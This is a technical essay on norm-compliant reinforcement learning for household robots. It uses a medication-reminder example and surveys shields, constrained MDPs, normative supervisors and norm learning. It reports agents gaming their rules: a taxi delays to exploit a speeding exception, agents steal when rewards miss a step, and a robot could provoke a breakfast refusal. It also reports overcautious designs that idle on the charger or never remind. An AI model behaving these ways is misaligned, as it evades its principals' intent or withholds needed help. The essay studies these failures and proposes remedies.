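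Interrupting a phone call to prevent an injury seems right, but whether the robot leaves the glass there forever depends on the discount factor. With a factor of 0.995, the penalty for the permanent mess would be 200 and the total penalty 203.98, so the robot would vacuum the glass instead. If avoiding damage strictly outranked cleanliness, the robot would leave the glass whatever the discount factor. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether a future violation should count for less than a present one.

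Weights let a designer specify that a little dirt is acceptable but a lot of dirt is worse than an interruption. They also require someone to decide that an injury is exactly 200 times as bad as damage to the robot. The exact figure hardly matters in these scenarios. With a weight of 2,000 for injuries, the penalty for leaving the glass for one step would still be at least 251, and the robot would still vacuum it. The weights would need more care if the penalties for the robot's options were closer together.

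### Many norms at once

Kasenberg and Scheutz's method takes exponentially more time and memory as the number of norms grows. Krishnamoorthy, Luo and colleagues reduce the time and memory needed in *A Computational Framework for Integrating Task Planning and Norm Aware Reasoning* by using the fact that most norms apply only in certain contexts. For example, a rule about the bedroom doesn't matter while the robot is unloading the dishwasher.

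One method divides the problem into smaller *modular normative MDPs*, with one policy for the task alone and another for each norm, or group of norms, that can apply in the same state. As the robot moves, it checks which norms are active and uses the matching policy. If active norms contradict each other, the robot follows the one with the highest priority. Penalties for the remaining norms are added to the task reward, so the condition on weights still applies to each smaller MDP.

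Krishnamoorthy and colleagues compared this modular version with a model that contains every norm at once, using 50 randomly generated problems. The full model's computation time grew exponentially, and they couldn't compute it for more than 20 norms on a machine with 128 GB of memory. The modular version handled more norms but collected somewhat less reward.

They suspect that the robot sometimes went round in circles. Suppose the policy for the kitchen sends the robot down the hallway, but a norm in the hallway makes it turn back. The kitchen policy doesn't include that norm, so it sends the robot down the hallway again. When the robot detects that it is repeating an action in the same state, it switches to a policy that takes both sets of norms into account. This ends the loop, but the robot has already lost time. In one of their traffic examples, a simulated car drives towards a road,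 finds that it may not use the road in that direction, and has to turn back.

This approach suits rules about places better than rules about order. The rule that medication follows breakfast applies from the start of the morning until she has eaten, so the robot can't leave that rule out for long.

### Strict priority and its costs

If the medication rule has lexicographic priority over speed, the robot won't bring the pillbox early to save a minute, however small the risk. Designers therefore don't have to work out whether the rule's penalty weight should be 100 or 1,000.

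The same strictness causes trouble when a trivial norm ranks above the task. If the family ranks "make no noise in the hallway" above serving breakfast, every trip through the hallway counts as a violation because it makes some noise. The policy with the fewest violations is then to stay on the charger, however much the family values breakfast.

Even an important norm can have this effect. A robot that gives reminders will occasionally misjudge whether she has finished eating and remind her too early. Staying silent removes that risk, so the robot will never remind her if avoiding early reminders has strict priority over giving reminders at all. It could choose the fastest policy only among those with exactly the same risk of a violation, and in a home with any uncertainty there may be very few such policies.

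One solution is to set a threshold for each aim except the last, beyond which further improvement doesn't count. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) define this formally in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*. If the threshold for an aim is τ, the robot compares policies by the smaller of τ and each policy's value on that aim. All policies that reach the threshold therefore count as equally good on that aim, and the robot uses the next aim to choose between them.

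For the morning routine, the family might choose this ranking:

1. An early reminder on at most one morning in 1,000
2. All three tasks finished within 60 minutes
3. Breakfast after the shower
4. Speed

On an ordinary morning, the robot follows the expected order and finishes in 45 minutes. If a visitor delays the shower by 12 minutes, the expected order takes 57 minutes, so the robot waits. If the delay is 30 minutes, the expected order would take 75 minutes, so the robot serves breakfast first and finishes in 40, assuming the bathroom is free by the time she wants to shower. The family has chosen limits in minutes and mornings, which are easier to discuss than penalties in points.

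But the robot has no incentive to do better than a threshold. If it never gave an early reminder by accident, it could bring the pillbox with breakfast on one morning in ten. With a 1% chance of a violation each time, it would average exactly one violation per 1,000 mornings. A threshold therefore lets the robot violate norms to save time, but limits how often.

Alternatively, the family can specify a *slack*, which limits how far the robot may fall short of the best possible result. For a journey, Tercan and Prabhu give arriving within 30 minutes as an example of a threshold, and taking at most 20% longer than the fastest route as an example of a slack. A slack adapts to circumstances, since even the fastest possible routine takes longer on a difficult morning. However, they note that an earlier slack-based method guarantees the desired policy only with slacks that are generally too small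 to be useful.

Learning with thresholds is also difficult. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a common method, thresholded lexicographic Q-learning. In each state, the robot goes through its aims in order of priority and keeps only the actions with the highest value for each, treating all values above the threshold as equal. Tercan and Prabhu found that this can fail even on simple tasks where the robot's top aim is to reach a goal and its lower aims concern how it gets there. For example, if a robot sent to the kitchen can still get there after waiting a minute, waiting counts as acceptable. The same is true a minute later, so a robot whose lower aim is to avoid noise could wait forever.

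Their alternative changes the policy in small steps. Each step improves the most important aim that is still below its threshold, in a direction that should not worsen the aims ranked above it. *LPPG-RL* (2025) uses a related method for robots with continuous states and actions and enforces a strict order of priorities without hand-chosen weights.

Tercan and Prabhu also point out that a designer can solve the problem as a series of simpler ones. For the morning routine, the designer would first check whether any policy satisfies the limit on early reminders, then add the 60-minute limit, and then the shower rule. With a 30-minute delay, no policy satisfies all three, so the designer gives up the shower rule. This method takes at most one check for each aim, but each check requires solving a separate constrained planning problem.

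## Can a norm be enforced outside the reward?

A limit of one early reminder in 1,000 mornings, like the one in the family's ranking, describes acceptable behaviour without assigning a penalty to each violation. A designer can impose such a limit while the robot learns, or block forbidden actions while it works. Saving time then can't compensate for a violation that the limit rules out. But a rule this firm also applies on mornings when everyone would prefer an exception.

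### A cap on violations

A *constrained MDP* has one reward to maximize and a separate quantity to keep below a limit. If T(π) is again the expected task reward of a policy π, and D(π) its expected number of violations, the problem is to

maximize T(π) subject to D(π) ≤ d

The family's limit sets d to 0.001 for the medication rule. Suppose this is the only rule. Starting with the medication takes 38 minutes and breaks the rule, while the fastest order that follows it (breakfast, shower, medication) takes 40.

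A common training method attaches a penalty λ, called a *multiplier*, to each violation and adjusts it after every round of training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(D(π) − d))

The step size η controls how quickly the multiplier λ changes. The multiplier rises when violations exceed the cap and falls when they stay below it. Suppose λ starts at zero, η is 0.5, and the robot finds the best policy in every round. The robot gives the medication first for five rounds, while λ climbs to about 2.5. The robot then loses more points for a violation than it gains by saving two minutes, so it switches to breakfast first.

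The designer doesn't have to work out that the penalty must exceed 2. But the multiplier adjusts only to mornings that occur in training, so the shower rule's multiplier can still be too low when a visitor is in the bathroom, just as a fixed penalty can.

After the switch, λ falls by 0.0005 per round. About 1,000 rounds later it drops below 2, and the robot gives the medication first for one round. This happens because the cap permits one violation in 1,000 mornings. The best policy uses that full allowance by choosing the forbidden order with probability 0.001, which saves an average of 0.12 seconds a morning.

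A cap of zero would prevent this, but the multiplier would then keep growing as long as any risk of a violation remained. As under strict priority, the robot could then give no reminders.

Makarova and Abbas distinguish their method from constrained MDPs because its constraints are logical formulas instead of numbers. The difference is small for the medication rule, because an automaton can turn the probability of breaking the rule into an expected count.

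### Removing actions

A *shield* removes forbidden actions before the robot can choose them. For the medication rule, it can use the automaton with the states "waiting", "cleared" and "broken". The shield removes the reminder from the robot's list of actions in "waiting" and restores it once breakfast finishes. The robot still chooses among the available actions based on the speed reward, so with this rule alone it serves breakfast, helps with the shower and then gives the reminder.

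Besides the reminder itself, the shield has to block actions that could lead to a violation later, such as bringing the pillbox on the breakfast tray. One way to compute the shield is to start with all states in which nobody has broken the rule, then repeatedly discard any state where every action might lead out of the set. In the remaining states, the shield allows only actions whose possible outcomes all stay within the set. It therefore blocks bringing the pillbox early even if she would take the pill too soon on only 0.001% of mornings.

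A shield also works from the start of training, whereas a robot that learns from penalties has to break rules to discover them. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little (2025) trained a simulated supermarket shopper by ordinary reinforcement learning. Early in training, it could commit more than 50 violations in a single attempt, such as running into shelves or leaving without paying.

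The shield needs an accurate model of what each action can lead to, but a realistic model can make it too strict. If the model includes the chance that the robot has misjudged whether she has finished breakfast, the shield blocks every reminder. A designer can avoid this by allowing actions whose risk stays below some threshold.

### Makarova and Abbas's algorithm

Makarova and Abbas combine such a threshold with a logic of obligation, in which an agent ought to ensure that something is true if it is true whenever the agent acts optimally. The agent's duties therefore depend on how optimality is measured. Makarova and Abbas assume a second, implicit reward that represents the norms, because if speed were the measure, the robot's only duty would be to act quickly. The robot should choose the policy with the highest task reward among those that maximize the implicit reward.

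They never write the implicit reward down. Doing so would require a criterion for which courses of events deserve a high score, and that criterion would itself call for a logical rule. They acknowledge this circularity. The algorithm uses only the content of the duty, which is a formula with a probability threshold. For the medication rule, it might be

P≥0.9 (¬m U b)

The formula requires a probability of at least 0.9 that the robot gives no reminder until breakfast is finished. The logic explains why the formula counts as a duty, but the algorithm would treat any other constraint of this form the same way.

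This formula is false whenever breakfast doesn't happen, so if the resident refuses breakfast on 5% of mornings, no policy can satisfy it with a probability above 0.95. A threshold of 0.99 would therefore leave the algorithm without an acceptable policy to start from. With a threshold of 0.9, the algorithm could accept a shortcut that led to early pills on another 5% of mornings.

The algorithm improves a policy one state at a time:

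1. Start with a policy that meets the threshold from the starting state.
2. For each state s, compute x(s), the probability that the current policy satisfies the formula from there.
3. For each action a in s, compute Y(s, a), the average of x over the states that a can lead to, weighted by their probabilities.
4. Discard the actions whose Y is below the threshold. If the formula can no longer come true from s, keep all of them.
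5. Among the remaining actions, find the one with the highest expected task reward, and switch to it if it improves on the current action.
6. Repeat until no state changes.

Makarova and Abbas first tested this on the four-state model, where the agent had to reach a target state with probability at least 0.4. Two changes raised the policy's value from 69.98 to 70.39 and then to 71.05, the best possible value under the constraint. The probability of reaching the target rose from 0.44 to 1, so satisfying the constraint didn't require giving up any reward here. With a different formula on the same model, the best acceptable policy had a value of only 69.98, and the algorithm found it in eight steps.

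The algorithm guarantees only a local optimum, meaning that no single change of action would improve the policy. On the six-state model of a robot moving among obstacles, it stopped at a value of 26.03 with one formula, while the best acceptable policy was worth 78.71.

Makarova and Abbas then had the algorithm sometimes choose at random among the remaining actions. With a harder formula, which required the robot to reach a goal without first entering a hazard, at most 42 of 100 runs found the best policy, and this happened when the algorithm chose at random 40% of the time. They did not run the home-care example, which would need many more states.

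### A gap in the proof

Makarova and Abbas argue in their proof that every update preserves the constraint, because step 4 keeps only actions with a high enough probability of success. However, the constraint applies to the starting state, while step 4 checks the probability from the state in which the robot takes the action.

Suppose the threshold for the probability of success is 0.4. From the start state, the robot reaches state u with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails. Its current action in u always succeeds, so the policy succeeds with probability 0.5 and meets the threshold. Another action in u brings more reward but succeeds with probability only 0.4. Step 4 keeps this action because 0.4 is not below the threshold, and step 5 switches to it. The policy now succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which violates the constraint. The algorithm doesn't undo the change, because the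 old action in u brings less reward.

The same thing could happen at breakfast. Suppose the resident sits down to eat on 95% of mornings and the threshold is 0.9. A shortcut at the table that satisfies the medication rule 90% of the time would pass the filter, but the overall probability of satisfying the rule would fall to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, below the threshold.

The filter can also be too strict. On one morning in a thousand, the resident may be so unsettled that even the best action keeps the rule with a probability of only 0.8. The filter would then discard every action, even though such mornings are too rare to have much effect on the probability, measured from the start, of keeping the rule.

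The algorithm can fix both problems by recomputing the probability from the starting state under the changed policy before each switch, and rejecting the switch if that probability is below the threshold. This requires an extra calculation for each action it considers, and the final policy is still only a local optimum. The gap did no harm in the first four-state experiment, where the final policy reached the target with probability 1.

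### When no action complies

Sometimes a robot can't avoid breaking a rule. Scheutz and Little point out that shields don't help in such situations, because they are designed for settings where every state has a safe action.

A *normative supervisor* is a component that reasons about written norms and can choose among violations. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) adds one to an already trained agent. At each step, the supervisor receives the agent's state and a list of possible actions and translates them into a logic that allows rules to have exceptions. A theorem prover then works out what is obligatory or forbidden. The supervisor removes the actions that break a norm, and the agent's policy picks the best remaining action.

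The logic also includes *counts-as* rules, which connect abstract norms to concrete actions. The paper's example is Pac-Man with a ban on eating ghosts. The game has no "eat" action, so a rule makes moving north count as eating a ghost if a vulnerable ghost is within range in that direction. For the home-care robot, putting the pillbox beside the resident's plate could count as a reminder. A fasting day could be an exception that keeps the prover from concluding that an early reminder is forbidden.

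If no action complies, the supervisor scores each action as the number of norms it keeps minus the number it breaks, ignoring norms that don't apply. The action with the highest score is the "lesser evil".

Suppose the robot must give the reminder by ten o'clock, but the resident hasn't eaten by then. A reminder would meet the deadline but break the rule about order, and silence would do the reverse, so both score 0. If a third norm forbids interrupting phone calls and she is on the phone, silence scores 1 and a reminder scores −1, so the robot doesn't remind her about her pill. The designer can prevent this by ranking the medical rules in the logic, which resolves the conflict before the supervisor calculates the scores.

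The supervisor's log can also reveal missing norms. In a second version of the game, Pac-Man was allowed to eat one kind of ghost but not the other. Neufeld and colleagues achieved full compliance only after adding norms they had identified from the log.

### If she refuses breakfast

The resident may not want breakfast. The rule against medication reminders before breakfast has no exception for this, so a shield enforcing it would block the reminder all day, and she might miss her medication.

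The other designs also have trouble with this case:

- **The constrained MDP.** If she refuses breakfast on 5% of mornings and the cap is 0.001, the robot can remind her on at most one in 50 of those mornings.
- **Makarova and Abbas's algorithm.** If her refusal is final, the formula can no longer come true, and step 4 keeps every action. The robot then does whatever brings the most task reward, as if there were no rule.
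- **The normative supervisor.** Silence complies with the rule about order, so the supervisor never looks for a lesser evil. It notices a conflict only if the household has also stated a duty to give the reminder.

A shield enforces the rule exactly, but the rule doesn't cover what the household wants when breakfast doesn't happen. Giving the reminder anyway isn't clearly right, since the drug may be harmful on an empty stomach. A better specification would require the robot to contact a carer or pharmacist if she refuses breakfast. That action should be available in every state, so that the robot always has a useful action it is allowed to take.

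### Can the robot justify what it did?

Suppose the resident's daughter asks why the robot didn't give the reminder. If the robot learned from a single reward, it could report that the expected total was −46 for staying silent and −52 for giving the reminder, but not that the difference came from a rule about breakfast.

Scheutz and Little argue that agents trained by reinforcement learning never form any principles, so they can't reason with norms, trade them off or cite them in a justification. They consider this the most important weakness of using reinforcement learning for norms. People expect justifications, especially when someone has broken a norm. An agent with explicit norms can point to the one it followed, even when two norms conflict.

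The argument is strong against a reward that combines everything into one number, but weaker against reward machines and restraining bolts, which keep each rule as a separate formula or automaton. A robot with such an automaton could at least report that it was still waiting for breakfast to finish. Scheutz and Little themselves suggest that reward machines could help an agent switch between sets of norms.

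One method derives rules from demonstrations. If the demonstrators always take the same action in a state, the agent treats it as obligatory. If they take different actions, all of those are permitted. All other actions are forbidden. The agent then uses reinforcement learning only to choose among permitted actions.

The test task was to find the shopping baskets in the simulated supermarket. The agent learned an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 states that mattered. It committed no violations, and it completed the task almost every time from the beginning of training, while an ordinary learner needed about 1,500 attempts to become reliable.

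This supermarket was deterministic, so the agent always stayed in states it had seen in the demonstrations. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that chance could take it to an unfamiliar state, which it would treat as forbidden without having learned a way out. In a home, the resident's refusal of breakfast could easily be such a state. The demonstrations came from an agent trained by reinforcement learning, with a penalty of 1 point per step and 50 per violation. The experiment therefore shows that explicit rules can make learning faster and safer, but these rules were based on good behaviour that came from a reward.

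### Supervision during training

The normative supervisor addresses part of Scheutz and Little's criticism. Its rules are explicit, and the theorem prover can show how it reached each conclusion. If a doctor changes the prescription so that the pill comes before breakfast, the household can edit the rule without retraining the robot.

However, the policy behind the supervisor has learned nothing about norms. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, notes that such an agent can't learn to avoid situations where compliance is impossible. Suppose it is 9:20, breakfast and the shower each take 25 minutes, and the reminder is due after breakfast but before ten. Starting the shower breaks no rule, so the supervisor allows it. Breakfast then ends at 10:10, too late for the reminder. The robot could have kept both rules by serving breakfast first.

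One remedy is to use the supervisor during training. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022), the theorem prover determines when to punish the agent. The agent learns about violations separately from its ordinary task, and the method worked regardless of the size of the punishment. The robot can then learn that starting the shower at 9:20 leads to a violation 40 minutes later.

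That version couldn't handle contrary-to-duty rules or determine which of two non-compliant actions was worse. Neufeld's 2024 paper therefore counts the violations for each state and action. It also stores the supervisor's conclusions, which makes training much faster because the theorem prover doesn't have to run at every step.

Training with the supervisor lets the robot learn the rules and plan ahead, but the robot has to learn again when the rules change. Filtering actions avoids this retraining because the supervisor can apply a new rule immediately, although it checks only one step at a time.

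### The Pinocchio pipeline

In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) builds a larger system of this kind. The learning agent corresponds to Pinocchio, who does whatever brings a reward, and the supervisor to Jiminy Cricket, who advises him. The supervisor consists of several *avatars*, models of the people and organizations with a stake in the robot's behaviour.

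The avatars argue about whether a norm applies in the present situation. For the medication rule, the family's avatar might argue that today is a fasting day, which would suspend the rule. The pharmacist's avatar might reply that this drug always requires food. The system accepts arguments that nobody attacks, rejects the arguments that these defeat, and repeats the process with those that remain. Nothing attacks the pharmacist's argument, so the system accepts it and rejects the family's, and the rule applies. If the robot has given a reminder without breakfast, it receives a violation signal of −1.

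The robot keeps separate estimates of future violations and future reward, and gives strict priority to avoiding violations. It can therefore still act when every option breaks a rule.

Developers can remove the avatars after training, which keeps the stakeholders' information private. After an accident, investigators can reconnect the avatars to check which norms applied. This would show whether the robot broke a rule, but would only partly explain why, since its decisions come from learned estimates. A user can switch some norms on or off if the robot trained with that option, but can't add a new norm without retraining.

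The pipeline also includes ARIA, a program that extracts exceptions to a norm from records of past decisions. Alcaraz tested it mainly on standard classification datasets, on subjects such as wine and medical diagnosis, where it was about as accurate as an ordinary classifier.

Alcaraz tested the learning agent as a simulated taxi on a 10-by-10 grid. The taxi loses a point for each slow step and half a point for each fast one, and earns 100 for delivering a passenger. Norms forbid it to speed, drive on the pavement or stop on the road, with exceptions that depend on circumstances. The highest possible reward without a violation was 79. After two million training steps, the taxi scored 77 without breaking a norm. It lost the other two points because it couldn't tell when the time of day was about to change.

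In a further test, the taxi could save time by cutting across a single square of pavement. The strict version went around, while a version that tolerated one violation took the shortcut and earned more. These tests show that the robot can learn both the norms and the task in a small world where breaking rules saves time. They compare only versions of the same design, so they don't show whether that design works better than other supervisors.

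Alcaraz credits Makarova and Abbas's method with stronger formal guarantees, including avoidance of forbidden states, although the gap in the proof weakens that claim. The Pinocchio pipeline offers no formal guarantees.

### Exceptions that the robot creates

In one version of the taxi test, the taxi lost no points for time until it had picked up a passenger. It learned to wait until evening so that it could speed without breaking any norm, because a taxi with a passenger then counted as late and was allowed to speed.

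Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance*. People do it too. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, some adopted dogs so that they would be allowed outside. The household's solution for a refused breakfast could have the same problem. If the robot is allowed to give the reminder once the resident has refused, it can save time by getting her to refuse, for example by offering breakfast at five in the morning.

To prevent this, Alcaraz has the agent learn which of its actions make an exception more likely. The agent counts as responsible for an exception if another available action would have made it less likely. When the agent is responsible, it still tries to obey the suspended norm, as long as doing so doesn't cause an actual violation.

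Alcaraz compared three variants in six small deterministic worlds. In one world, a tram can wait for extra passengers and then speed because it is late. The policy with the highest reward behaved correctly in only one world, while the three variants behaved correctly in four, five and six. Alcaraz designed the worlds to represent the different forms of norm avoidance, so these results mainly show that the methods work as intended.

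The definition of responsibility makes the robot responsible even for a refusal at eight o'clock, because the resident could never refuse breakfast if the robot never served it. The simplest variant would therefore withhold the reminder again.

The variant that succeeded in all six worlds can excuse the robot if it brought about the exception while pursuing another goal in the best available way. Whether this helps depends on how the designer states that goal. If the goal is to serve breakfast, offering it at five works as well as offering it at eight, so the robot is excused either way. If the goal is for her to eat breakfast, the robot is excused only if it offers breakfast at eight, because she is much less likely to eat at five.

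## Where does the robot get the household's order and norms?

Penalties, automata and shields can only enforce a rule that someone has stated. In the home-care example, the people who know the rules are the resident, her family, her carer and her pharmacist, and few of them could write a temporal-logic formula. A robot could instead watch them, learn from stories about similar errands, accept corrections, or start from surveys of what people expect. (Many robots now also get norms from language models, whose training text covers a great many homes but not this one.)

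| Source | What it supplies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | The order people follow in this home | Whether the order is a rule or a habit, rare exceptions, and what else people would have allowed |
| Stories | The usual course of an errand, including steps that a speed reward would skip | Steps too obvious to mention, and anything peculiar to one family |
| Corrections and instructions | What people object to, and sometimes why | Situations that haven't come up yet |
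| Surveys | What people in a country tend to expect | What this household wants |

### Inferring rules from a dinner table

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, recorded six people setting a dinner table a total of 71 times. A motion-capture system tracked their wrists and eight pieces, including plates, cutlery and a mug. The program had to recover the true rules from the recordings: to keep clear of the centrepiece, to place every piece the meal called for, and to put down the large plate, then the small plate, then the bowl.

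It considers only three kinds of statement: something must always be true, a piece must eventually be in place, or one piece must come before another. Any combination of such statements is a candidate set of rules. The program begins with a prior probability for each candidate and adjusts it after every demonstration:

- **If the demonstration satisfies the candidate**, the candidate gains support. Each additional statement in it doubles that support, because people are less likely to satisfy a strict set of rules by accident.
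- **If the demonstration breaks any of its statements**, the candidate loses support. The penalty is large enough for one such demonstration to cancel four that comply.

Suppose a robot watches five mornings, and breakfast comes before medication on all of them. If the order were decided by a coin toss, this would happen one time in 32. The observations therefore raise the probability of a set of rules that includes "breakfast before medication" by a factor of 32 relative to the same set without it.

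There are too many combinations to check all of them, so the program samples 10,000 and produces a list of candidates with a probability for each. With one prior, the true rules were always among the five most probable candidates. With another prior, which favoured longer chains of ordered steps, the most probable candidate also required the fork to come before the spoon, an order nobody had asked for but people had followed in 67 of the 71 demonstrations.

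Shah and colleagues regard such extra rules as unnecessary restrictions that don't cause incorrect behaviour. This is true of forks and spoons, but in a home an extra rule could be a nuisance. If the resident has always showered before reading the newspaper, the robot might refuse to bring her the paper in bed.

### Acting on rules that may not exist

A robot could simply adopt the most probable set of rules, but this works badly. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, compare it with plans that take several candidates into account. In the plan they recommend for rules learned from demonstrations, called *minimum regret*, the robot's reward at the end of a run is

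J = Σ P(φ) × (+1 if the run satisfies φ, −1 if it doesn't)

Here φ is a candidate and P(φ) is its probability. Suppose the robot must put out a bowl, and there is a 30% chance that the plate has to come first. Placing the plate and then the bowl satisfies both candidates and earns 1. Placing the bowl first earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The robot therefore places the plate first, even though the household probably has no such rule.

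The test used the distribution learned from 30 table-setting demonstrations because it was the most uncertain. It contained 25 candidates, and the true rules were only the fourth most probable. The robot could place the eight pieces in 6,720 valid orders. The table shows the results of 20,000 simulated runs with each plan.

| Candidates the robot takes into account | Rule violations | Different orders used |
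|---|---|---|
| All 25 (minimum regret) | 3 | 1,962 |
| The 4 most probable, covering 90% of the probability | 5 | 4,253 |
| The 3 most probable, covering 70% | 13 | 4,882 |
| Only the most probable | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The most probable candidate lacked one of the true order rules, so the robot followed that rule only by chance and broke it about half the time. On a real robot arm, it led to 8 violations in 20 runs, while the other plans had none. The cautious robot made almost no mistakes, but it used fewer than a third of the valid orders.

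This caution sacrificed little reward because the reward depended only on the rules. A reward for speed changes the result. In the morning routine, giving the medication first saves 2 minutes compared with the order breakfast, shower, medication. If the penalty for an early reminder is 6 points but the robot assigns the rule a probability of only 0.3, the expected penalty is 1.8 points. This is less than the reward for saving 2 minutes, so the robot gives the medication first. The penalty would have to exceed 6.7 points to prevent this. A penalty large enough for a known rule may therefore be too small for a rule that the robot has learned from a few mornings.

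### When a habit looks like a rule

More demonstrations reduce the uncertainty, but the robot can still infer the wrong rule. In one of Shah and colleagues' simulations, an agent could visit five places in any order, and ten demonstrations were enough for the program to infer that there was no order rule. People vary their routines less, and someone who keeps her pills next to the kettle may take them after breakfast every day without caring about the order. The calculation assumes that a person with no rule would pick an order at random each time, so it counts every repetition as further evidence of a rule. After a month, the robot assigns near certainty to a rule that doesn't exist.

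*A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes norms from habits by whether people demand them of each other. Many people put milk in their coffee and queue to buy it, but they only insist that others queue. A recording of people buying coffee would show both customs equally often, so to tell them apart, the robot needs to find out how people react when someone breaks with each custom.

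In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020), the robot watches some demonstrations, performs the task in the way it is least sure about, and asks the teacher whether the result was acceptable. If it has always seen the fork placed before the spoon, it might place the spoon first to learn whether the order matters. When people taught a robot to set a table this way, the rules it learned had an average similarity of 0.86 to the true ones, where 1 would be a perfect match.

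This is a sensible way to learn about cutlery, but the robot should ask about medication in words, because trying out the version it is unsure of would mean giving her the pill on an empty stomach.

Asking also helps with permissions, which demonstrations rarely reveal. Suppose the resident finishes her coffee promptly on every recorded morning. The recordings then show no one either letting her linger or hurrying her. Scheutz and Little's rule for their supermarket shopper forbids any action that no demonstrator takes, so under that rule the robot might not be allowed to wait. Even if her carer does wait one morning, the robot can't tell whether the carer had to wait or was merely allowed to. Malle and colleagues describe the same difficulty with prohibitions. In a community that follows its norms, a learner sees few violations and so few reactions to them.

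Exceptions are hard to learn because they may be missing from the demonstrations. Thirty recorded mornings, for example, may not include a fasting day. In *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, Guo, Wang and colleagues call it extremely challenging to get demonstrations for every combination of task and context. Ten yes-or-no facts about a morning, such as whether it is a fasting day or whether there is a visitor, give 1,024 contexts.

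Their method learns a separate reward for each norm and a function that estimates which norms are active in the current context. The computation then grows linearly with the number of norms instead of exponentially with the number of facts. This makes better use of the demonstrations, but if none shows a fasting day, the robot still has no evidence of what to do on one.

### Stories and the pharmacy robbery

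Stories can supply steps that a robot would otherwise have no reason to take. *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), by Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of Georgia Tech, introduced Quixote, a system that uses stories this way. In their example, a robot has to fetch a prescription as quickly as possible. The fastest way is to rob the pharmacy, but people who describe a trip to the pharmacy usually mention waiting and paying.

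Quixote turns such descriptions into a reward in several steps:

1. **Collecting stories.** Many people each write a short account of the same errand in ordinary language.
2. **Finding events.** A program groups sentences with similar meanings, so "she paid the pharmacist" and "he handed over the cash" become one event. It drops sentences that fit no group.
3. **Ordering them.** The program works out which events normally come before which others and which are alternatives. The result is a graph of ordered events.
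4. **Building a tree.** Each path through the tree is one acceptable version of the errand.
5. **Assigning rewards.** The robot's state includes its position in the tree, much as it would include the memory state of an automaton. The robot earns points for an action that takes it to the next event.

The position in the tree also keeps the robot from collecting points repeatedly for the same event, for example by walking in and out of the pharmacy.

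In *Learning from Stories*, Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl tested the last two steps in a simulated town with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. They wrote the 213 stories themselves, so the test doesn't show whether the system can extract the right events from other people's stories. The agent earned up to 10 points for each new event, depending on how many stories included it, and lost 1 point for each step without one.

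The trained agent got a prescription, withdrew money, bought the drugs and went home. When a medical examination failed, which happened a quarter of the time, the agent tried the other doctor. If that failed too, it bought a weaker drug that didn't need a prescription, and it never stole anything.

They also showed people recordings of the story-trained agent next to recordings of another agent and asked which was more humanlike. The story-trained agent won 74 of 108 comparisons with an agent rewarded only for bringing home the drugs, lost 20, and tied the rest. Against an agent that copied human players' actions, it won only 14 of 91 comparisons and lost 42.

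The reason for the losses matters for household robots, because a robot can keep every rule and still do things in an odd order. When the first examination failed, the human players kept trying to get a prescription before doing anything else. The stories allowed either order, so the story-trained agent went to the bank in between because that was faster, and viewers found this less natural.

The method also depends on matching each event in a story to the right action. When Harrison and colleagues removed single events from the tree, the agent mostly still behaved well. But when they removed withdrawing money or buying either drug, it went back to stealing, because stealing takes fewer steps and paying no longer earned a reward. The agent could also steal when a program matched events to actions by comparing words. The program matched "buy strong drugs" to both purchasing them and picking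 them up, and picking them up without asking for them is theft. The agent then paid only if the reward for purchasing was large enough to make up for the extra step.

A designer can use stories to identify which steps to reward, but still has to check that the rewards outweigh the time saved by skipping those steps. A step's frequency in stories is a poor guide to its importance. If rewards are based on frequency and one writer in ten mentions that the patient ate before taking the pill, that step earns 1 point out of a possible 10.

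Stories also describe what is typical, which isn't always what is right. In another paper, *Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) collected accounts of a bank robbery from online workers and used them to direct a simulated robber, a teller and the police. When they rewarded the simulation only for reaching an ending, the police arrived at once and arrested the robber before he took anything. The stories were meant to make the robbery unfold as people expect. For a home robot, someone would have to choose stories about people behaving well.

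### Correcting and instructing the robot

A robot can learn several things from one correction. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, imagine a cleaning robot that reaches for a mug and hears "Don't, that's Casey's!" The robot learns that the mug belongs to Casey and that it shouldn't pick this mug up, and it gets a hint of a general rule about Casey's things.

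The system stores general rules, exceptions and ownership separately. A general rule might be "don't throw anything away if somebody owns it". Exceptions are permissions for particular objects, so the robot may be allowed to handle all of Blake's things except a favourite pencil. The system represents ownership as a probability because the robot often has to guess who owns an object from where it lies and who last used it.

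When someone forbids an action that no rule covers, the program searches for a rule that would forbid it without forbidding much that people have allowed. When someone allows an action that a rule forbids, the program narrows the rule. People can also state a rule directly, which the program then narrows to fit earlier examples, because "don't touch my stuff" may mean "don't touch it while I'm using it".

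In simulations with 20 blocks and three owners, Tan and colleagues had the robot learn three rules from examples. When the robot was certain who owned each block and received examples for half of them, its rules were right about 94.5% of the time. With examples for a quarter, this fell to 78.7%. A robot that assumed everything was allowed would have been right 58.3% of the time.

In another test, the robot had to throw away all the blocks it was allowed to, and a simulated person corrected it after each mistake. It made about 6 mistakes, compared with 15 for a robot that learned nothing. This is good progress within a single task, but each mistake was a block that the robot wrongly tried to throw away or wrongly kept. Corrections are therefore a bad way to learn about items such as medication, where one mistake could do harm, though they are reasonable for old newspapers.

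A similar remark in the morning routine would be "Not yet, she hasn't eaten!" It also contains a fact, a ban and a general rule. But Tan and colleagues' system can't express rules about time, and it doesn't resolve conflicts between norms. To learn that eating comes first, it would need something like the temporal statements in Shah and colleagues' work.

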